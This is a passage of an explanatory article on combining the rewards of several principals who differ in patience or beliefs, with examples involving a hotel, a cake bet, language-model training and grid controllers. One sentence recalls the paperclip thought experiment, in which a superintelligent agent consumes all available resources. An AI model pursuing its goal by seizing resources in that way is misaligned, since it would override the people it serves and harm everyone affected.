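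The third theorem concerns modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. One example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. In any one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward. But no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible.

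These tasks lack different things, and only some of them need memory.

| Task | Example | What an ordinary reward would need |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable policies | Choose a different action in each of two states | The previous action |
| Aversion to risk | Prefer a sure $900,000 to an even chance of $2 million | The discounted total so far and the date |
| Favouring the worst-off principal | Prefer a coin toss to either of its results | No added information is enough |
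| Keeping options open | Always be able to return to the start | Knowledge of how the environment works |
| Weighted sum with different discount factors | Play once, then work | The accumulated factors |

The third row shows a more serious limit than the one Pitis found. In Diamond's example of two people with equal claims, a coin toss gives each an even chance, so the worst-off person expects more than if the agent picked one of them. An expected sum of rewards can't rank the toss above both of its outcomes, however much the agent remembers.

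A guaranteed minimum has the same effect. The hotel plan that secures at least 4.3 for Bob is a lottery between waiting two years, which gives him too little, and waiting three, which has a lower sum. The designer ranks the lottery above both options. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind can violate the independence and continuity axioms. Pitis's changing weights satisfy all of the axioms after every history.

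More recent work keeps the rewards and changes how the agent combines them. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the discounted sum with other quantities that a program can compute one reward at a time, such as the largest discounted reward or the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment return relative to volatility. They do this because redesigning the reward for such goals often requires a larger state.

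The hotel fits this scheme because its owners receive identical payments. A program can evaluate any plan correctly without knowing the date by keeping two totals of those payments, one for each discount factor, and adding them at the end. But it still needs the changing weights to choose the best plan. If it instead chooses each year's action by comparing the added totals, it plans afresh every year, and the hotel never expands.

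### Is a single reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. Even a simple reward might require many abilities in a rich environment. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects could benefit from understanding tides, using tools and persuading people to help. Silver and colleagues hold that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time" and attitudes to risk. They argue that methods designed for several objectives seldom generalize, while a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

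In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a vector of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a vector of length one. An agent that sees each objective separately can learn about all of them at once, adapt quickly when priorities change, and explain which trade-off led to a decision. They also make a safety argument, comparing the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

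Part of their case is that no weighted sum can select certain compromises. Suppose two principals value three plans at 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, one principal has a weight of at least 1/2, so that principal's favourite plan scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4. Pitis's axioms don't support this complaint, because a coin toss between the first two plans gives each principal an expected 5, which both prefer to the compromise. Someone who still favours the compromise, to make sure each principal gets something, has to give up the usual Pareto principle.

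Vamplew and colleagues come closest to the theorem when they discuss animals. They note that an animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hours or days before responding to hunger, and they conclude that such objectives "could not be aggregated in a single reward signal". That conclusion is too strong, because even if pain and hunger had different discount factors, one number per step could combine them correctly, provided that it also depended on the past. A difference in urgency also doesn't always mean a difference in discounting. An animal's hunger is part of its present state, and an ordinary reward can depend on that state.

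The theorem supports keeping the objectives separate until somebody applies the weights. Suppose the hotel pays $4 million to Alice alone in one case and to Bob alone in another. The sum of the rewards is 4 in both cases. By year 2, Bob's relative weight is 1/4, so the payment to Alice should count as 4 and the payment to Bob as 1, but the two can't be told apart from the sum. Whoever applies the weights therefore needs the separate rewards. The agent doesn't need them if a designer applies the weights and the agent knows enough about the past to act on the result.

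Silver and colleagues are right that a scalar reward can express different trade-offs over time, as long as it can depend on more than the environment's state. The theorem has no bearing on whether maximizing such a reward would produce intelligence or be safe.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

Weights also have to change when principals have the same discount rate but different beliefs about what will happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes but still disagrees.

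If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second arrangement, which is effectively a bet on the cake's color.

A robot with fixed weights can't give the whole cake to Alice when it is one colour and to Bob when it is the other. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. The robot gives Alice everything only if r is at least 2/3, and Bob everything only if r is at most 1/3, so no single r allows both.

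The right weights follow from the sum that the robot maximizes before it sees the cake. Write A and B for the utilities that Alice and Bob will get. The sum is

w_A · [0.9 · A(red) + 0.1 · A(green)] + w_B · [0.1 · B(red) + 0.9 · B(green)].

If the cake is red, the relevant terms are 0.9 · w_A · A(red) and 0.1 · w_B · B(red). A red cake therefore multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, and a green cake does the reverse. In general, each principal's weight is multiplied by the probability that principal gave to what the agent observed. Hayashi's rule for disagreement about probabilities has the same form. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a rule of this kind for any number of steps, and Critch and Russell returned to the subject with Nishant Desai in 2018.

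Pitis's rule comes from the same rearrangement, with the discount factor in place of the probability. If principals differ in both patience and beliefs, both factors apply:

w_i′ = w_i · γ_i · P_i(observation).

If the principals start with equal weights and have the hotel owners' discount factors and the beliefs about the cake, a red cake would reduce Bob's relative weight to 1/18 and a green cake would raise it to 4.5.

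The next table compares the two rules separately, starting from equal weights.

| | Different discount factors (hotel) | Different beliefs (cake) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains weight | The more patient principal | The one who predicted better |
| Bob's relative weight after one step | 1/2 | 1/9 if red, 9 if green |
| Average that Alice expects in advance | 1/2 | 1 |

The principals agree to different things in the two cases, as the last row shows. Bob knows from the start that he will lose influence because he is impatient, and he accepts this in return for more say over the early years. In the cake example, neither principal expects the other to gain influence on average. Alice expects Bob's relative weight to be 0.9 · 1/9 + 0.1 · 9 = 1, and Bob expects the same of hers.

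The two rules coincide when impatience is a belief about survival. Suppose neither owner discounts the future, but Alice thinks the hotel has a 2/3 chance of surviving each year and Bob thinks it has a 1/3 chance. They each value every plan as before. If the hotel is still open after a year, Alice has predicted better, and the rule for beliefs multiplies her weight by 2/3 and Bob's by 1/3, as the rule for discounting does. But a survey of the building might settle a disagreement about survival, whereas it could not show Bob that he is wrong to dislike waiting.

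Bets also have a drawback with no parallel in the case of patience. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from betting on the cake's colour, but whatever the colour, one of them gets 30 and the other nothing. Splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total. If the robot knew that red and green were equally likely, it would expect the bet to give each of them 15, less than the 20 from an equal split. Pitis objects to the 2018 work on these grounds, arguing that when the agent is better informed than its principals, acting on their separate beliefs serves them badly, and it would be better to bring those beliefs together. The hotel's owners, by contrast, agree on what every plan will pay and when, so the 14.11 they expect from waiting two years is what the plan delivers, judged by the preferences they held at the start.

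## Where the problem arises in agents that serve many people

Differences in patience matter only if an agent makes decisions over a long enough period for them to add up. If one principal has an annual discount factor of 0.95 and another has 0.80, the impatient principal's relative weight should fall by 0.3% over a week and by 82% over ten years. An agent that finishes its work in a week can therefore keep the weights fixed with almost no loss, but doing so would cause a larger loss for an agent that runs a building for ten years.

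The conflict arises only if the agent makes further decisions as the consequences unfold. Consequences may continue long after the agent's last decision, but each principal can value them at their own rate, and the designer can add those values into one final reward.

### Language models

Most training of language models avoids the conflict because it treats each answer as a complete task. People, other models or automatic checks score the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. *Hista and Numca* (2026), *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) and *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) all use a reward that comes only when the answer ends, with no discounting. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement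 Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1 and that researchers rarely try anything else.

Differing time preferences therefore don't matter within an answer. If Alice's score is 8 and Bob's is 6, an equally weighted reward is 14, however many tokens the answer has. Even if Bob lost interest faster than Alice as answers grew longer, one final score could reflect that, because the state already contains every token. The survey reports that developers usually combine aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy in a fixed weighted sum. The theorem is no argument against this as long as all the aims share a discount factor, though there may be other objections.

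Some researchers do use a discount factor below 1, to keep answers short. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that with a factor of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens earns the same reward as a correct answer of 300. With a factor of 0.9999, the short answer would keep 97% of its reward and the long one practically nothing. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried discounting on mathematics problems and got shorter answers with the same average accuracy. Selection partly explains that match, since the researchers reported the setting that gave the shortest answers among those that had maintained accuracy in training. Lower factors could make the models less accurate. The factor here is a training setting and doesn't represent anybody's patience.

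The conflict can return when someone consults the same model day after day. Suppose a user asks every morning how to divide their time between work and play, and the training score is the equally weighted sum from the work-and-play example. "Play today and work from tomorrow" scores 3.20, and "start work today" 3.00. A model with no memory of earlier conversations gives the first answer every morning, and a user who follows the advice never works. Each answer has the highest score available that day, so scoring answers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

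The discount factor matters directly when an agent is trained on whole conversations. *YIELD* (2026) provides 2,281 dialogues, including journalistic interviews and oral histories, for training agents that draw information out of people. The return for each question includes the information in all later replies, discounted turn by turn. A reporter with a deadline may want a lower discount factor than an archivist who has all afternoon. If one agent serves both, its single factor determines how many turns it uses on questions that yield information only in later replies.

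### Systems that keep making decisions

Agents that learn and act indefinitely are more exposed to this problem. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that such an agent has to weigh outcomes across time, objectives and uncertainty, and revise the trade-offs as priorities change. It adds that a fixed discount factor is "not a neutral model" of preferences over sequences. The table gives examples of questions that a single discount factor could settle without anyone having discussed them.

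| System | Principals who may differ in patience | What a single discount factor would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot | Partners who share a home | Whether to cook a better dinner tonight or do upkeep that prevents repairs next year |
| Recommender system | Viewers and advertisers | How many clicks tonight to give up for what viewers gain over the year |
| Long-running business agent | Owners who plan to sell and owners who plan to stay | Whether to raise this year's profit by postponing maintenance |
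| Shared infrastructure | Households and long-term investors | Who bears a shortage first and who bears it later |

Suppose the recommender system can show either a short clip worth 1 to an advertiser tonight or a language course worth 0.05 a day to the viewer from tomorrow on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the course is worth 4.95 and the system recommends it, but with a factor of 0.9 the course is worth only 0.45 and the system recommends the clip. The choice changes at a factor of about 0.952. A developer who picks 0.9 because it makes training more stable may not notice that it also favors the advertiser.

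Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, examine how automatic controllers should share out grid capacity, bus services, data networks and similar resources. The controller must add up costs over time, average them over random outcomes and combine them across people, and the order of these operations can change the result. In one of their examples, two people face a task twice. Each time, one of them can do it at a cost of 10, or they can split it at a cost of 8 each. Splitting is better if each round is judged by the cost to whoever is worse off (8 against 10). Taking turns is better if the costs are first totalled for each person, because each bears 10 instead of 16.

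Hall and colleagues note that the order of the operations doesn't matter if the controller adds up everyone's costs. But their criteria don't discount, and different discount factors would break this equivalence. Suppose the two people are Alice, with a discount factor of 2/3, and Bob, with a factor of 1/3, and they take turns. If Alice goes first, the cost is 10 to her and 3.33 to Bob, or 13.33 in total. If Bob goes first, the total is 16.67. A controller that adds the costs in each round and then applies one discount factor to the sums rates the two orders equally, whatever factor it uses.

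A grid operator could face this choice when the network can't carry all the available solar power and some producers have to cut their output. Hall and colleagues report that Texas lost about 8% of its potential solar output this way in 2018. If households took turns cutting back, those that discount heavily would gain most from a later turn. Hall and colleagues mention differing time preferences only among the open challenges.

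A controller may also need memory to make up for past shortfalls, as their bus example shows. An operator has 13 buses for a city and a suburb, and city demand varies unpredictably from day to day. In simulated weeks when city demand happened to be high every day, a controller that planned for equal expected benefits left a large gap between the two areas' benefits. A controller that used the totals actually realized tracked past service and made up for shortfalls, which greatly reduced the gap. Accumulated factors don't provide this compensation because they don't depend on how well each principal has fared.

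### Measuring a person's discount factor

Putting this into practice requires estimates of each principal's discount factor. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is your discount factor?* (2024), infer the factor from behaviour. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the rewards and sees the person's complete policy, and that this policy is optimal for some constant discount factor. They then look for every factor that would make the policy optimal.

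Their method uses Richard Smallwood's 1966 result that the action changes in just one state at each of the finitely many discount factors where the optimal policy switches. So the algorithm needs to compare the observed policy only with policies that differ from it in one state. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 900 of these, out of 10¹⁰⁰ policies. For each one, the algorithm solves a polynomial equation for the discount factors at which the two policies are equally good, and checks whether the observed policy is optimal there. The solutions that pass are the possible ends of the range.

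One policy usually leaves a wide range of possible discount factors. An owner who expands the hotel reveals only that her factor is at least 4/7. Further offers narrow the range. If the expanded hotel pays X million dollars a year instead of 6, expanding is worthwhile when the factor exceeds 4/(X + 1). Alice would expand for 6 or 5.2 million but not for 4.8 or 4.5, so her factor is between 0.645 and 0.690.

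Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues narrow the range in the same way, by observing an agent through 20 changes of environment and keeping only the discount factors that fit every policy. They ran four simulations with 10 to 100 states and a true factor of 0.9. Two of the final ranges were 0.90 to 0.90 after rounding, and the others were 0.87 to 0.90 and 0.87 to 0.91. In 2026 the same three researchers published a sequel, *Active discount factor elicitation via reward modification*, which, as its title says, elicits the factor by changing the rewards. The hotel offers above are a simple example of this.

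Unlike people, the simulated agents optimized perfectly. In a four-state example from the 2024 paper, one policy is optimal only for discount factors of about 0.91 and above, but it comes within 10% of the best achievable value for any factor from 0.09 up. An observer who allows for mistakes of that size therefore learns almost nothing about the discount factor from seeing that policy.

*Individual subjective discounting* used roughly 15,000 choices by more than 2,000 people and found significant differences in their discount rates, so the theorem's premise is realistic. But real people also raise a difficulty that the simulations leave out. In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand measured the same people repeatedly and found that their discounting varied over fairly short periods, so a single measurement may reflect a passing mood.

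The observer often doesn't know the rewards either. An owner who refuses to expand may be impatient, or may dislike building work. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their behaviour, has to assume a discount factor or fit one along with the rewards. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that a fitted factor may be an artefact of the method, because people tend to discount hyperbolically and no constant factor describes them. Imposing one common factor on everybody would avoid the measurements but override people's own time preferences.

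### How errors grow

The agent multiplies by the estimated factor at every step, so a small error compounds. If the true factor is γ and the estimate is g, the principal's weight after t steps is wrong by a factor of

(g/γ)^t.

Suppose a principal's true discount factor is 0.9 and the estimates run from 0.87 to 0.91, the widest range in the simulations. After ten steps, the low estimate gives the principal 71% of the correct weight and the high estimate gives 112%. After fifty steps, the figures are 18% and 174%, nearly a tenfold difference.

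Late errors do little harm when judged from the starting date, because the principal cares little about late rewards. With an estimate of 0.87, the error in what a reward is worth today peaks at 10% of the reward's undiscounted size after about eight steps and falls to 0.4% after fifty. But giving a principal less than a fifth of the proper weight at step fifty is a serious mistake for the people living with the agent's decisions then.

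Errors in estimating discount factors can also make the less patient principal appear more patient. Suppose a second principal has a factor of 0.905. The first principal's relative weight should fall to 0.57 after a hundred steps, but if the first principal's factor is estimated at 0.91, it rises to 1.73. Since the most patient principal eventually controls the plan, the agent ends up following the wrong one. A designer can guard against this by computing the plan at both ends of each factor's estimated range and finding the date from which the choices differ. Before that date, better measurements wouldn't change the agent's actions.

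### Agents that choose at random

Language models usually pick each token by chance, with better options more likely, whereas the theorem concerns an agent that simply prefers one prospect to another. Pitis extends the argument by starting from the probabilities. Give every option a positive score Ω, and let the agent choose option 1 over option 2 with probability

Ω₁/(Ω₁ + Ω₂).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to turn people's comparisons of answers into reward scores. Pitis defines the preferred option as the one with the higher score, and each option's value as V = k · log Ω, where k is a positive constant. The choice probabilities are therefore proportional to e^(V/k), a rule called softmax. A larger k makes the choices more random.

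Designers who combine softmax agents commonly add the agents' values, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, so in practice the impossibility still applies whenever the discount factors differ. In the work-and-play example, let k be 0.1. On the first day, playing on the second day is worth 0.02 less than working, so an agent choosing then would play with probability 45%. On the second day, playing is worth 0.20 more than working under equal weights, and the probability rises to 88%. With the updated weights of 0.5 and 0.9, it stays at 45%.

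The aggregate discount γ_Σ sets the scale of the values, which affects the choices of a softmax agent but not those of an agent that always takes the best action. On day 31, work is worth 0.3 more than play if γ_Σ is 0.9, so the softmax agent works with probability 95%. If γ_Σ is 1, the gap is 0.013 and the probability is 53%. The designer would therefore have to choose γ_Σ and k together.

Pitis calls this extension practical and not normative, because the softmax rule lacks the justification that the axioms have. The rule implies that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two. In a well-known counterexample, a commuter takes the car or a red bus equally often. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the rule requires probabilities of one third each, but a commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time. Choosing in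 proportion to the odds can also be irrational. If a light is red 70% of the time, guessing red 70% of the time is right in only 58% of cases, compared with 70% for always guessing red. Pitis notes some theoretical work that might provide a better foundation for softmax choice, and would welcome one because the practice is so common.

Nobody appears to have trained a large model with accumulated weights. Pitis's numerical examples have a single environmental state, and Bahmani and colleagues computed plans for randomly generated problems without training a language model. Even for objectives that share a discount factor, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* calls the use of established multi-objective methods in language-model training "largely unexplored".
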